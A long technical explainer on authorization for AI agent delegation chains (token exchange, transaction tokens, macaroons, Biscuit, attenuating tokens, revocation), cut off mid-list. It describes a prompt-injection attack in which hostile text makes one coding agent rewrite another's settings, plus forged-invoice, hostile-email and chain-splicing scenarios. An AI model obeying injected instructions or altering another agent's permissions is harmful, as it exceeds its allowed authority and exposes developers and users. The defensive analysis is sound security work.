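Developers sometimes use two coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on the same project so that one can review the other's work. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) that hostile text could make one agent change the other's settings, so that the other would run the attacker's code the next time the developer used it. Willison (2025) noted that well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings by then, but that running a second agent undid this protection.

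The attack misused Copilot's permission to write files and, through it, the permissions the developer had given Claude Code. Nothing checked whether one agent could alter another agent's permissions. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve its protections. In March, Kaplan (2026) reported in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked even as agents became better at protecting themselves.

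This was not strictly a delegation failure, because Copilot gave Claude Code no task or token. A complete record of delegations would have shown nothing unusual. Narrower permissions would still have blocked the settings change with little disruption, since writing source code rarely requires access to another agent's configuration. The general instruction files that many coding agents read would be harder to protect, because a developer may well want an agent to update them.

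The file changes in Rehberger's attack, the share purchase in Unit 42's and the ServiceNow leak have a simple cause in common, which is that an agent could do something its current task did not require. *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, published by WorkOS, which sells authorization software for agents, attributes the first two to protocols not designed for agents that reason and delegate. That explanation does not fit either case well. Rehberger's two coding agents communicated only through shared files, without a protocol, and Unit 42 expects the same weakness in any protocol that retains conversation history.

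Ana's payments agent is harder to protect in this way because its task is to pay invoices. If the invoice-reading agent puts the forged €480 invoice on its list, a token limited to the payments on that list will also authorize paying the forgery.

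## Narrowing permissions through an authorization server at each hop

Ana's assistant can exchange its token at the authorization server for one that covers only the four genuine invoices, €1,300 in total, and give the payments agent that token instead of a copy of its own. This is called token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardised as RFC 8693 in January 2020. Each handover goes through the server first, so the server can refuse it.

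### Two exchanges in a row

Suppose for now that one authorization server serves every agent in version B. One of the four invoices is in pounds, so the payments agent asks a currency agent to convert €320.

1. The assistant sends the server its own token, which represents Ana's authority, and a second token that identifies the payments agent. It asks for permission to make the four payments.
2. The server validates both tokens, checks its policy and issues a new token, which the assistant hands to the payments agent.
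3. The payments agent sends the server this new token, along with one that identifies the currency agent, and asks for permission to convert €320.
4. The server issues a third token, and the currency agent presents it to the conversion service.

| Token | Permission | Names in the "act" field, newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Up to €500 per payment, €2,000 in total | Assistant |
| After the first exchange | Four listed payments, €1,300 in total | Payments agent, assistant |
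| After the second exchange | One conversion of €320 | Currency agent, payments agent, assistant |

Each exchange wraps the previous "act" field in a new one. Leaving out the amount, the third token would contain:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "conversion-service",
  "scope": "convert",
  "act": {
    "sub": "currency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "payments-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
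    }
  }
}
```

Ana remains the subject throughout. The number of names may not match the number of hops, because an agent that exchanges its own token again, perhaps to change the audience, can appear twice.

An exchange leaves the old token valid. The assistant can still spend €2,000 and the payments agent can spend €1,300, so together they could spend €3,300 unless the payment service counts both tokens against Ana's one grant. An exchange also does not tie the new token to the old one. If Ana cancels, the server can refuse further exchanges, but the standard does not require it to revoke tokens it has already issued. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and the new token in one of Jones and colleagues' examples lasts one minute.

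### Only the current actor counts

Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, which is the outermost name in "act". The names nested inside identify earlier actors and are "informational only". The conversion service may therefore refuse the currency agent because it distrusts that agent or because the scope doesn't cover conversions, but not because the assistant took part earlier.

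The server can still limit what each agent passes on under this rule. If the payments agent asks for €1,500, the server can compare that with the €1,300 in the token it received and refuse. RFC 8693 leaves this comparison to the server's policy. The server also needs a rule for what counts as narrower, which is not obvious when one permission is for payments and the other is for a currency conversion. A rule against widening doesn't require narrowing, so an assistant that asks for the full €2,000 on the payments agent's behalf will get it unless the server has a stricter policy.

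The conversion service cannot verify from the token that any narrowing took place, because the token names three agents but contains only the last permission. If the server had mistakenly given the payments agent €5,000, the currency agent's token would look the same. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, list this among the gaps they want to close.

The gap seems tolerable with a single server, because the service already relies on that server for Ana's identity and the expiry time. It matters more when several servers each issued part of the chain, or when an auditor has to find out which hop allowed too much.

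### Transaction tokens inside one domain

A payment request that reaches the payments company may pass through a gateway, a fraud check, a ledger and a program that contacts the bank. Exchanging the access token before each call would add delay, while forwarding the original token would let any of these programs use it elsewhere.

In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose a single exchange at the entrance to a trust domain, where the gateway trades the access token for a signed token that covers one transaction within that domain. Every program that receives this transaction token must pass it on unmodified.

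The example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The token identifies the user, the transaction and the domain, and it fixes the action, the stock and the quantity. It expires after six minutes. Ana's token could fix the payee and the amount, so a compromised ledger program could not change €320 to €3,200 without invalidating the signature.

The service that issues transaction tokens must not grant more scope than the original token had, and it must refuse the request if it cannot determine that scope. A program can request a replacement token partway through the transaction, and the replacement may narrow the permissions but not widen them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacement "potentially negates the primary purpose" of the design, which is to keep the transaction's details constant.

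Transaction tokens therefore set a limit once for the whole domain instead of narrowing it at every hop. This suits a fixed series of programs that all need the same facts, but it works less well for an agent that decides halfway through what to do next, because nobody could have listed that action at the start. A stolen transaction token also works until it expires. Programs can reject a transaction number they have seen before, but this is difficult when many copies of a program run without shared memory.

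The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on the draft, which was last revised on 30 July 2026. In August the draft still needed the write-up that must accompany it to the IETF's steering group. That submission is planned for December.

### Identity chaining between domains

In version B, Ana and the payments company use different authorization servers. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the following way to connect them.

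1. The assistant finds out which authorization server protects the payments agent.
2. It asks Ana's authorization server to exchange its token for a grant addressed to that other server.
3. Ana's server checks the request and returns a signed grant, which in the draft's example lasts 60 seconds.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the payments company's server.
5. That server verifies the signature and issues an access token of its own.
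6. The assistant uses this token to call the payments agent.

The two servers must already trust each other, usually because their operators have exchanged keys. An assistant that, mid-task, finds a useful agent at an unknown company cannot use this method until the operators have set up that trust.

Either server may change the fields as they cross the boundary, such as by translating Ana's identifier into the one the other company uses or removing details that company doesn't need. In one of Schwenkschuster and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a payment gateway the customer's transaction limit but not the account type. Ana's server must also check that the assistant isn't asking for more than its original token allowed.

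The draft does not specify the format of the translated fields, so the two companies have to agree on what the fields mean. If "payments" covers only invoices in Ana's domain but also covers standing orders at the payments company, her permission could expand when it passes from one domain to the other, even though both servers followed the rules.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues also recommend that the second server not issue refresh tokens, because the assistant could use them to keep getting access after Ana had revoked its permission at the first server.

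Of the two drafts, identity chaining is closer to publication. In August 2026 it was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before it becomes a Proposed Standard. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026) propose a way to join it to transaction tokens, but their *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* is an early draft.

How agents should combine these parts was still under discussion in the summer. *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026), the minutes of a June meeting of the IETF's workload identity group, records a request that the group's guidance for agents cover chains of several agents.

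### Making the chain itself verifiable

Liu and colleagues, of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, propose adding a "delegation_chain" field next to "act". At each exchange, the authorization server adds a signed record of who delegated to whom and when. The record can also include the delegated scope and a signature from the delegating agent. With both signatures, a compromised server cannot invent a delegation on its own, and an agent cannot later deny one it made.

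The third token in Ana's chain would contain one record for the assistant's handover of four payments and another for the payments agent's handover of a €320 conversion. The conversion service would verify the signatures, check that the agent that received authority in the first record gave it in the second, and confirm that the scope never grew.

This would close the gap, but only if the server fills in the scope, which is optional. In the minimal form of the record, the service sees only the scope in the token presented to it, so it has nothing to compare that scope with. Some deployments would record a detailed policy instead. Liu and colleagues concede that a computer may be unable to decide whether one policy is narrower than another, and in that case they let the service rely on the server's signature. They also describe the receiving server at a domain boundary re-signing earlier records.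 The service then relies on that one server for the accuracy of the whole history, unless the agents have signed too.

The June version also contains a mistake in the rule for checking that the records connect. Its formula compares the wrong ends of neighbouring records and, applied literally, would reject the draft's own two-hop example. The explanation beside the formula is correct and the mistake is easy to fix, but it suggests that the text is still at an early stage.

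Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. Liu and colleagues recommend a limit of five hops, but that could still add 5 KB, and many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers by default. The server can instead store the chain and put a link in the token, but a service that needs to read the chain must then make another request.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, focus on which agents took part. Their authorization server gives each workflow a random identifier that never changes. Each exchange that extends the chain may add an agent to the end, but nobody may insert, remove or reorder earlier ones. These tokens are exempt from the "informational only" rule, so a service could refuse a payment because of an agent earlier in the chain.

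For evidence of the chain, operators can rely on the server's record or have each agent sign its own step in a way that commits it to the earlier ones. They also choose whether the token shows all the agents, some of them, or only the current one. A payments company might prefer to hide its subcontractors from Ana's bank, but then the bank couldn't base decisions on who they were.

An agent's signed step covers the workflow, the earlier steps, the agents visible to it and the next target. Prasad and colleagues leave scope out of this definition, so a verified chain of these steps proves who acted and in what order, but not that anyone's permissions narrowed. A delegation chain with the scope filled in is more useful for Ana's limits than a chain of signed steps.

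Two other drafts differ on who signs. In the IETF draft *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), the issuing server signs a receipt for each hop, whereas in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), each agent signs its own. All four proposals were published between April and July 2026, so developers who want a verifiable chain now have to pick a format that may later be abandoned.

### Chain splicing

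*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned write-up sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, describes how a compromised agent could get an honest server to certify a false delegation chain. Chain splicing combines parts of separate, genuine chains into one that never happened.

In one of its scenarios, a software release manager's authority passes through a build agent to an agent that may deploy only to a test system. Separately, an on-call engineer's authority passes through an incident agent to a rollback agent, which may change the live system. The build agent has been compromised. It obtains a credential that identifies the rollback agent, perhaps from a log, and sends it to the authorization server with the release manager's token. Both are genuine, so the server issues a token in which the release manager's authority has passed through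 the build agent to the rollback agent.

Treating earlier actors as only informational does not prevent this attack, because the rollback agent is now the current actor, which services are supposed to consider. But the server can still cap the new token's scope. The release manager's token covers only the test system, so the new token should not open the live one. The attack would gain access only if a service granted it based on the rollback agent's name. Even if no service did, the log would attribute the action to the rollback agent, which did nothing.

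The write-up proposes that the audience of each step match the subject of the next. If the build agent's step was addressed to the test-system agent, a next step by the rollback agent would fail this check. RFC 8693 does not use the audience field inside "act", so the check needs new rules.

Matching names would not be enough when customers share an agent. If the payments agent works for both Ana and Ben, a step that ends at that agent in Ana's chain would match a step that begins there in Ben's chain, even though the steps belong to different jobs. Each signed step would also need a job identifier, such as the one Prasad and colleagues use.

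The match also would not stop a compromised agent from requesting a new step addressed to any agent it chooses. RFC 8693 already has a field for that problem, "may_act", which lists who may act for the subject. If the release manager's token listed only the build agent and the test-system agent, the server could refuse the rollback agent. The field gives no protection if a listed agent is compromised.

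The write-up is based on the text of the standard, analyzed with help from Claude and Gemini, and reports no test on a running server. The real case it cites is a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer's system they came from. The flaw was not a splice, but it shows that such checks do get left out.

### What the extra request costs

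Every handover requires at least one request to an authorization server, and a handover between companies requires two. The delay hardly matters for Ana's four invoices. It matters more when an assistant divides a large mailbox among 50 short-lived helpers, because the assistant needs 50 exchanges before they can start.

Agents cannot make new handovers while the authorization server is down. Agents that already have tokens can continue until the tokens expire, so short lifetimes limit how long agents can work during an outage as well as how long a thief can use a stolen token. A chain across two companies needs both companies' servers. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available about 99.8% of the time.

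The server also becomes a more valuable target. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server does not authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

In return, the operator can set policy for every handover in one place. If an agent is found to be compromised, a single rule can stop the server from granting it any more authority, whichever agent tries to delegate to it. The server can also take account of events since Ana gave her consent, such as her cancellation at noon, and it keeps a log of handovers that doesn't depend on what the agents report.

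The server can judge only what the request contains, so it would still approve the forged €480 invoice if the assistant had listed it.

For payments, where handovers are few and a mistake is expensive, the extra request to the authorization server seems well worth making. The case for it is weaker with helper agents that only read public web pages, because refusing their requests would prevent little harm.

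## Tokens that any holder can narrow but not widen

The assistant that divides a large mailbox among 50 helpers would not need 50 token exchanges if it could narrow its own token. For that it would need a capability token, which carries authority in itself, as Hardy's capabilities did, and lets its holder make a narrower token from it. An operating system can keep capabilities where programs cannot alter them, but a token sent between companies is text that anyone can edit. Cryptography therefore has to let each holder add a restriction and stop the next holder from deleting it.

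### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, achieve this with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short fingerprint. Nobody can compute the fingerprint without the key or work back from the fingerprint to the key. Suppose the payment service issues Ana's assistant a token of this kind, called a macaroon. The service picks a secret root key K and an identifier that will let it find K again. The signatures then form a chain:

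```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee = Harbour Print")
```

Each signature is the key for the next. The payment service computes s0 and s1, then gives the assistant the identifier, the first restriction and s1. The assistant adds the second restriction by computing s2, without contacting anyone. It sends the payments agent the identifier, both restrictions and s2, but not s1.

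The payments agent has s2 and can use it as a key to add a third restriction. To remove the second restriction, it would need s1, which it cannot recover from s2. If it deleted the words "payee = Harbour Print" and kept s2, the payment service would recompute the chain from K, get s1, and find that it does not match s2.

The service also checks that every restriction holds for the payment. If the payments agent adds "amount <= 900", the new signature is valid but the limit remains €500, because a payment has to satisfy both conditions. The service doesn't need to check whether a new restriction is narrower than the old ones, since an extra condition cannot permit anything new.

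A restriction can also require evidence from another service, such as proof that Ana is still logged in. The payments agent must then get a second macaroon from that service and present the two together. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party restrictions their main innovation.

HMAC is fast, taking 2.8 microseconds on one test server, compared with 458 for an RSA signature, a common kind of public-key signature. But checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with no restrictions, so in practice only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. That would suit a payment service that issues its own tokens, but not the payments company if it wanted to confirm Ana's limits before starting work.

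Macaroons also remain a niche technology. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an account from the hosting company Fly.io, describes them as "more talked about than implemented", and Madden (2024) cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

### Biscuit

Biscuit keeps the growing list of restrictions but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The first block of a token lists rights, and each later block adds checks that must succeed. A service needs only the issuer's public key to verify the token, and nobody can create tokens with that key. The payments company, the payment service and an auditor could therefore all check Ana's limits without being able to forge a token.

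Each narrowing uses a throwaway key pair. Birgisson and colleagues had already sketched this pattern, in which a signed token names a fresh public key and its holder receives the matching private key. The holder signs the next restriction with that private key, names another fresh public key, and passes the token on with only the newest private key. The next agent can add to the token but cannot rewrite what came before. A sealed token cannot be narrowed further.

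The hosting company Clever Cloud presented the Biscuit token design in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). The company found macaroon restrictions awkward because each one is only a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a small logic language, in which a limit might read `check if amount($a), $a <= 500`. As with macaroons, every check must pass.

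### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) extends OAuth so that a token's holder can narrow it. The tokens are signed JWTs that use the "authorization_details" field from RFC 9396 to list the tools an agent may call and the permitted values for their arguments. The authorization server issues only the root token, and agents derive all the others offline.

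Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which provides a reference implementation. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. As of October 2026, its latest version is dated 15 June and expires on 17 December.

A macaroon accumulates restrictions, but each of these tokens lists its full permissions, so the service that receives a chain has to compare every token with its parent, the token an agent derived it from. Six rules, which the draft calls invariants, govern that comparison and the final call.

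| Invariant | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation authority | The holder of the parent token must have signed the child | Deriving a token from a stolen copy |
| Depth | Each child is one step deeper than its parent, up to a maximum that a child may lower but not raise | Chains longer than the issuer allowed |
| Lifetime | The child starts no earlier and expires no later than its parent | Permission that outlasts its source |
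| Capability | The child covers no tool its parent lacks and limits each argument at least as strictly | Wider permission |
| Linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent | Moving a child from one grant to another |
| Possession | The agent making the call signs it with the private key that matches the last token | Use of a stolen copy |

The linkage rule matters when one agent holds several grants. Suppose Ana has given the assistant one token for invoices and another for travel, both of which permit payments, and the assistant derives a child token from the invoice token. Without the hash, the payments agent could present that child as if it came from the travel token, because the assistant's key signed it and its limits fit both grants. The payment might then go through even after Ana cancelled the invoice job, if she left the travel job active. This resembles the chain splicing described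 earlier, and the hash prevents it by tying the child to one parent.

For the capability rule, Niyikiza defines nine kinds of limit, including an exact value, a numeric range, a list of allowed values and a wildcard that accepts anything. A smaller range is narrower than a larger one, and an exact value is narrower than any range that contains it. A service must refuse any pairing of parent and child kinds that the draft does not list, even if the child's limit is narrower. For example, a child may not replace the range €0 to €500 with a list containing €80 and €120. For two invoices, the assistant would derive two tokens, which also avoids the unwanted combinations that lists allow in RFC 9396.

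Niyikiza describes the capability rule as the novel part, while the others rely on well-established methods. An automated search for mistakes in the capability rule has found none in cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. This is encouraging but is not a proof, and Niyikiza says the formal verification is still in progress.

### A payment of €120

At 11:30, Ana's authorization server issues the assistant a root token that lasts one hour and permits mail searches and payments of up to €500. The tools part would look like this:

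```
"tools": {
  "search_mail": {},
  "pay": {
    "amount_eur": {"constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 500},
    "payee": {"constraint_type": "wildcard"}
  }
}
```

This example would not work without the wildcard for the payee. Once a token limits any argument of a tool, a call to that tool must include every argument the token names and no others, and a child token must name exactly the same arguments. If the root token limited only the amount, no child could restrict the payee, and the payment service would reject any call that specified one. The root token's designer therefore has to anticipate which arguments later agents will want to limit. A child can add its own limits to an entry that has none, such as "search_mail" here.

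At 11:40, the assistant derives a token for an invoice of €120 from Harbour Print.

1. It obtains the payments agent's public key.
2. It leaves "search_mail" out of the new token and keeps "pay", with the amount set to exactly 120 and the payee to exactly Harbour Print.
3. It sets the expiry to 11:45 and the depth to 1. It also sets the maximum depth to 1, so the payments agent cannot delegate further.
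4. It adds the payments agent's public key and a hash of the root token.
5. It signs the result with its own private key.

Suppose the assistant also makes a token for €900, perhaps because a forged email misled it. The assistant can sign this token, and the signature will be valid. The payment service discovers the problem when it compares the token with its parent.

| What the service compares | Root token | Child for €120 | Child for €900 |
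|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Authorization server | Assistant: passes | Assistant: passes |
| Depth | 0, maximum 1 | 1: passes | 1: passes |
| Expiry | 12:30 | 11:45: passes | 11:45: passes |
| Tools | Mail search, payment | Payment: passes | Payment: passes |
| Argument names | Amount, payee | The same: passes | The same: passes |
| Payee | Anyone | Harbour Print: passes | Harbour Print: passes |
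| Amount | €0 to €500 | €120: passes | €900: fails |
| Hash of parent | None | Matches: passes | Not reached |

Adding "amount <= 900" to a macaroon limited to €500 would leave a working token with the same limit, while Niyikiza's format makes the whole €900 token invalid. Rejecting the token seems more useful for agents, because it exposes the attempt to widen the permission.

#### Checking the call

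To make the payment, the payments agent sends the payment service the root token, the child token and a signed request. The request contains the tool name, the arguments, the time and a number that the agent has not used before. The payment service then takes the following steps, and refuses the payment if any check fails.

1. It checks the size of the chain and confirms that no token appears twice.
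2. It verifies the root token's signature with the authorization server's public key, and confirms that the token is still current.
3. It compares each child with its parent, as in the table.
4. It checks that the last token covers the requested tool and arguments.
5. It verifies the signature on the request, confirms that the signed arguments match the call, and checks that the agent signed the request within about the last 30 seconds.

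The service needs the authorization server's public key in advance but doesn't need to contact that server. If the payments agent presented the valid €120 token and asked to pay €125, the chain would pass the third step, but the payment would fail at the fourth. A call with an extra argument, such as one marking the payment as urgent, would also fail at the fourth step.

For payments and other irreversible actions, the service must also remember the request numbers, or someone could submit the same signed request twice. The payments agent can still sign a second request with a new number and pay Harbour Print another €120 before 11:45. The format cannot limit a token to one payment, so the payment service has to count uses of the token or refuse to pay the same invoice again. Ana's total of €2,000 cannot go in the token either, because it covers several tokens.

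The tokens do not name Ana. Niyikiza left out the "sub" field because any agent in the chain could write anything there without the checks detecting it. A valid chain proves that permission came from the authorization server, was never widened, and passed through the holders of particular keys. Whoever runs the system has to keep a record of which key belongs to which agent and whose money is involved.

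### What a valid chain does not rule out

Niyikiza leaves some threats to other defences, including failures of components the scheme has to trust. Someone who steals the authorization server's signing key can issue root tokens for anything. A payment service that skips the comparison gets no protection from the chain. Someone who steals an agent's private key can use that agent's authority until its token expires. The tokens also don't stop an attacker from extracting an agent's prompt or model weights and using them to predict or manipulate its behaviour.

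The remaining threat is misuse within the limits, because the tokens do not restrict which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order, or how often. As with token exchange, an assistant that believes the forged €480 invoice can still get it paid. Niyikiza acknowledges that a misdirected agent can narrow a token in a way that serves an attacker.

Madden (2026) raised a different objection to Niyikiza's draft on the OAuth mailing list, asking what prevented an agent further down the chain from replaying the root token. In Niyikiza's scheme the parent token remains valid, and the payments agent has a copy of it because the payment service needs the whole chain. Adding a restriction to a macaroon, by contrast, removes the earlier signature, so the next agent never receives the wider token.

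Niyikiza (2026) replied that the parent token stays valid on purpose, because an assistant often derives several child tokens and keeps its own authority to do further work. The payments agent cannot use a copy of the root token without the assistant's private key. Niyikiza conceded that the scheme lacks this property of macaroons and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

This solution works if every agent has its own key and keeps it secret. It fails when a developer runs the assistant and its helpers in one process with access to the same key. A helper following instructions in a hostile email could then sign requests as the assistant, so its own narrower token would not restrict it.

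### Measured sizes and times

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses an ordinary signed JWT as its compact format for a single hop and a Biscuit token as its chained format for delegation. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) implemented both formats in Python and Rust and timed them on an Apple M3 Max, a laptop-class processor.

| Token | Size in bytes (Python / Rust) | Verification in milliseconds (Python / Rust) |
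|---|---|---|
| Compact | 356 / 356 | 0.189 / 0.049 |
| Chained, no delegation yet | 444 / 520 | 0.110 / 0.188 |
| Chained, 1 delegation | 832 / 940 | 0.178 / 0.292 |
| Chained, 3 delegations | 1,512 / 1,696 | 0.315 / 0.516 |
| Chained, 5 delegations | 2,196 / 2,448 | 0.447 / 0.745 |

Each delegation after the first adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five fits easily in an 8 KB web header. Niyikiza's tokens are larger, typically 1 to 4 KB each, so even a chain of two will often exceed the header limits of common proxies. Niyikiza advises sending chains in the request body instead.

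Rust is faster for the compact format but slower for the chained one. Prakash says this is because the Rust library evaluates the Datalog checks more thoroughly. If so, the two columns measure slightly different work. Both versions rejected all 100 attempts to widen a token's scope, budget or lifetime.

An agent cannot turn a compact token into a chained one by itself, so a developer who moves from version A to version B needs the issuer to create a new token.

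Prakash also timed a complete task in which one agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated to another. Creating, narrowing and verifying the token took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%, averaged over ten runs. Model calls took nearly all the rest. This weakens speed as an argument for offline narrowing, because even a 50-millisecond exchange with an authorization server would have added only about 2%. Prakash did not test such a server and leaves a comparison with OAuth to future work. A better reason to use these tokens seems to be that an agent can delegate while the server is unreachable, or to a company that has no arrangement with it.

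AIP rejected all 600 attacks in the security test, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each, and repeating a fixed check adds little information. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, exceeding the maximum number of delegations and delegating without giving a reason, break rules that ordinary JWTs do not have. The test shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it provides little evidence about attacks that Prakash did not anticipate.

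AIP has the same difficulty with totals as Niyikiza's format. A budget in an AIP token limits spending under that token but doesn't record how much has been spent, so the software running the agents has to add up what they spend.

### Withdrawing authority from a chain

The main drawback of offline narrowing is that permission becomes harder to withdraw. Suppose Ana cancels the invoice job at noon. Her authorization server has no record of the tokens the assistant derived, and the payment service does not contact the server before it pays.

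#### Short lifetimes

The simplest way to handle revocation is to let tokens expire quickly. Version 1 of AIP has no working revocation system and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes, with the last token in a chain lasting about as long as a single tool call.

A short-lived child token limits what the payments agent can do but does not limit the assistant. Ana's root token lasts until 12:30, so an intruder who has taken over the assistant can keep deriving new five-minute tokens for half an hour after she cancels. The root token's lifetime therefore matters most, and it has to be long enough for the whole task.

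#### Revocation lists

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) makes revocation part of the check. This rival to Niyikiza's draft, published in September for the IETF's workload identity group, links tokens with the same kind of parent hash and is meant to converge with that draft. Each token can also point to an entry in a status list, which the issuer publishes and the payment service downloads from time to time. The service refuses a payment if any token in the chain is listed as revoked.

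Because the service checks the whole chain, revoking Ana's root token disables every token derived from it, including ones the service has no record of. Revoking only the payments agent's token would stop that agent and any agent it delegated to, while the invoice-reading agent could continue.

The service can still accept a revoked token until it downloads the next revocation list. If it downloads the list every ten minutes, the list adds little protection for tokens that expire after five minutes. The list mainly helps with root tokens and other tokens that last longer.

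Macaroons make revocation easier because the issuer is also the verifier. The payment service can delete the record containing K, and every macaroon derived from K immediately stops working. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest a third-party restriction that requires fresh proof, perhaps only seconds old, that nobody has revoked the grant. The agent then has to contact another service regularly, so it loses some of the independence that offline tokens provide. Biscuit also supports expiry dates but relies on records kept outside the token for revocation.

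#### An online check

*Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, an IETF draft from July 2026, combines existing mechanisms to provide cascading revocation in real time. Asor describes this approach as using an online delegation server, which keeps the current tree of delegations and can immediately refuse a revoked token or any of its descendants. Asor regards online and offline checking as two halves of one design. If a server takes part in every hop, it already has the information an offline chain must carry.

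The difference affects how long payments could continue after Ana cancels at noon. Assume an intruder controls the assistant, the root token in the offline chain expires at 12:30, and all other tokens last five minutes.

| Arrangement | Latest possible payment |
|---|---|
| Offline chain with expiry only | 12:30 |
| Offline chain with a status list refreshed every two minutes | About 12:02 |
| Central token exchange, with the payment service checking signatures itself | 12:05 |
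| Online check before every payment | About 12:00 |

With central exchange, only the tokens already issued by noon keep working, so payments stop much sooner than in an offline chain without a revocation list. An offline chain with a frequently refreshed list can stop payments slightly sooner than central exchange.

#### Shared agents

Cascading withdrawal can also remove access that someone else granted. If the payments agent works for both Ana and Ben, her cancellation should not stop Ben's payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph. When one link is revoked, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path still authorizes it. For payments, each path would also need its own limits. Otherwise the agent could use Ben's grant to access Ana's account.

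### The terms in which a restriction can be written

Narrowing can enforce a restriction only if the token's language can express it and the service interprets it correctly. The token in the example limits the payee to "Harbour Print". If the payment service looks up that name in an address book that the assistant can edit, the limit gives little protection. A limit on the account number would be better. Niyikiza relies on each tool to translate an argument into the right resource, so a chain can be valid even when the money goes to the wrong account.

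File paths pose a similar problem. One kind of limit in Asor's draft requires a value to start with certain characters. An agent restricted to "/data/invoices/" could ask for "/data/invoices/../payroll", which has the required start but leads to the payroll folder, because ".." means the folder above. Niyikiza gives an example of a path limit that resolves ".." before comparing. Developers have to add that kind of limit as an extension, and a service that does not recognise it must refuse the call.

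The two drafts also differ on limits that the parent token does not include. Asor lets a child token limit the payee even if its parent restricted only the amount, so the issuer does not have to anticipate every argument. Niyikiza's rule is less convenient but stricter, because an agent cannot add an argument that nobody considered when issuing the token.

Biscuit's Datalog can express complicated conditions, and because every check must pass, nobody has to decide which of two conditions is narrower. But evaluating them takes computing time, and a hostile token could contain rules designed to exhaust the service. AIP therefore offers a simple profile with four fixed kinds of check and caps its most advanced profile at 1,000 steps. Niyikiza keeps the language small so that the service can always compare a child's limits with its parent's. Any extension to the language must include a comparison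 method that always finishes, never accepts a wider permission, and gives the same answer in every implementation.

Someone also has to choose the restriction. CAPMAS, a system covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions according to the meaning of the task, then uses macaroons to cryptographically prevent later agents from widening them. But the initial selection may depend on a model, which can choose badly.

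Ana's instruction to leave out disputed invoices can't be expressed as a limit on amount or payee. The assistant can follow it by deriving tokens only for undisputed invoices, but those tokens then contain its conclusions about which invoices are disputed, not Ana's instruction. If it misjudges one invoice, the payment service will receive a narrow, valid token for a payment she had told the assistant not to make.

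## Carrying the user's purpose along the chain

If Ana is disputing the €120 invoice from Harbour Print and the assistant overlooks this, the payments agent's token will still pass every check. Narrowing the token would not help, because its fields describe a payment and don't record which invoices Ana meant.

The same problem arises when an agent discovers during a task that it needs another service. In a blog post, McGuinness describes an agent preparing a renewal brief about a customer for a salesperson. The agent can read the sales records, then finds that it also needs the customer's billing history from another trust domain. It may find the right authorization server, obtain a token for the right service and pass every check. But none of those checks can establish whether billing history belongs in the renewal brief the salesperson approved.

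### Words, records and hashes

A chain can carry Ana's instruction in her own words, a structured record made from it (an intent record), or a hash or signature that protects the record.

| What the chain carries | What the payments agent gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own words | Every condition she stated, including the one about disputes | How to interpret them, and which invoices she disputed |
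| An intent record with fields for the goal, services, limits and expiry | Values that a program can compare with a payment | Whether whoever filled in the fields understood her |
| A hash or signature | Evidence that nobody has changed the record since she approved it | Whether a particular payment fits the record |

Copying Ana's words avoids the losses that Sun and colleagues measured. But she may not want another company to read everything she told her assistant, and a sentence in a prompt still isn't an enforcement point. A record suits programs better because they can compare €480 with €500, though they can't do much with "disputed" without a list of disputes.

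Anyone who holds the record can recompute its hash to check that nobody has altered it. A party that holds only the hash can tell that two requests refer to the same record, but it cannot read the task.

An unaltered record is not evidence that an action is legitimate. When the assistant pays the forged €480 invoice, Ana's record is intact and its hash matches, because the forger never needed to change what Ana had approved.

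### The OAuth Mission draft

RFC 9396 lets a client describe a permission in detail, but McGuinness objects in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* that such a description conveys authority and not a task. McGuinness's remedy is a durable record of the task, called a mission, specified in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an individual IETF draft dated 6 July. For Ana's invoices, it would work as follows.

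1. The assistant sends a proposal directly to Ana's authorization server, so that nobody can alter it in the browser.
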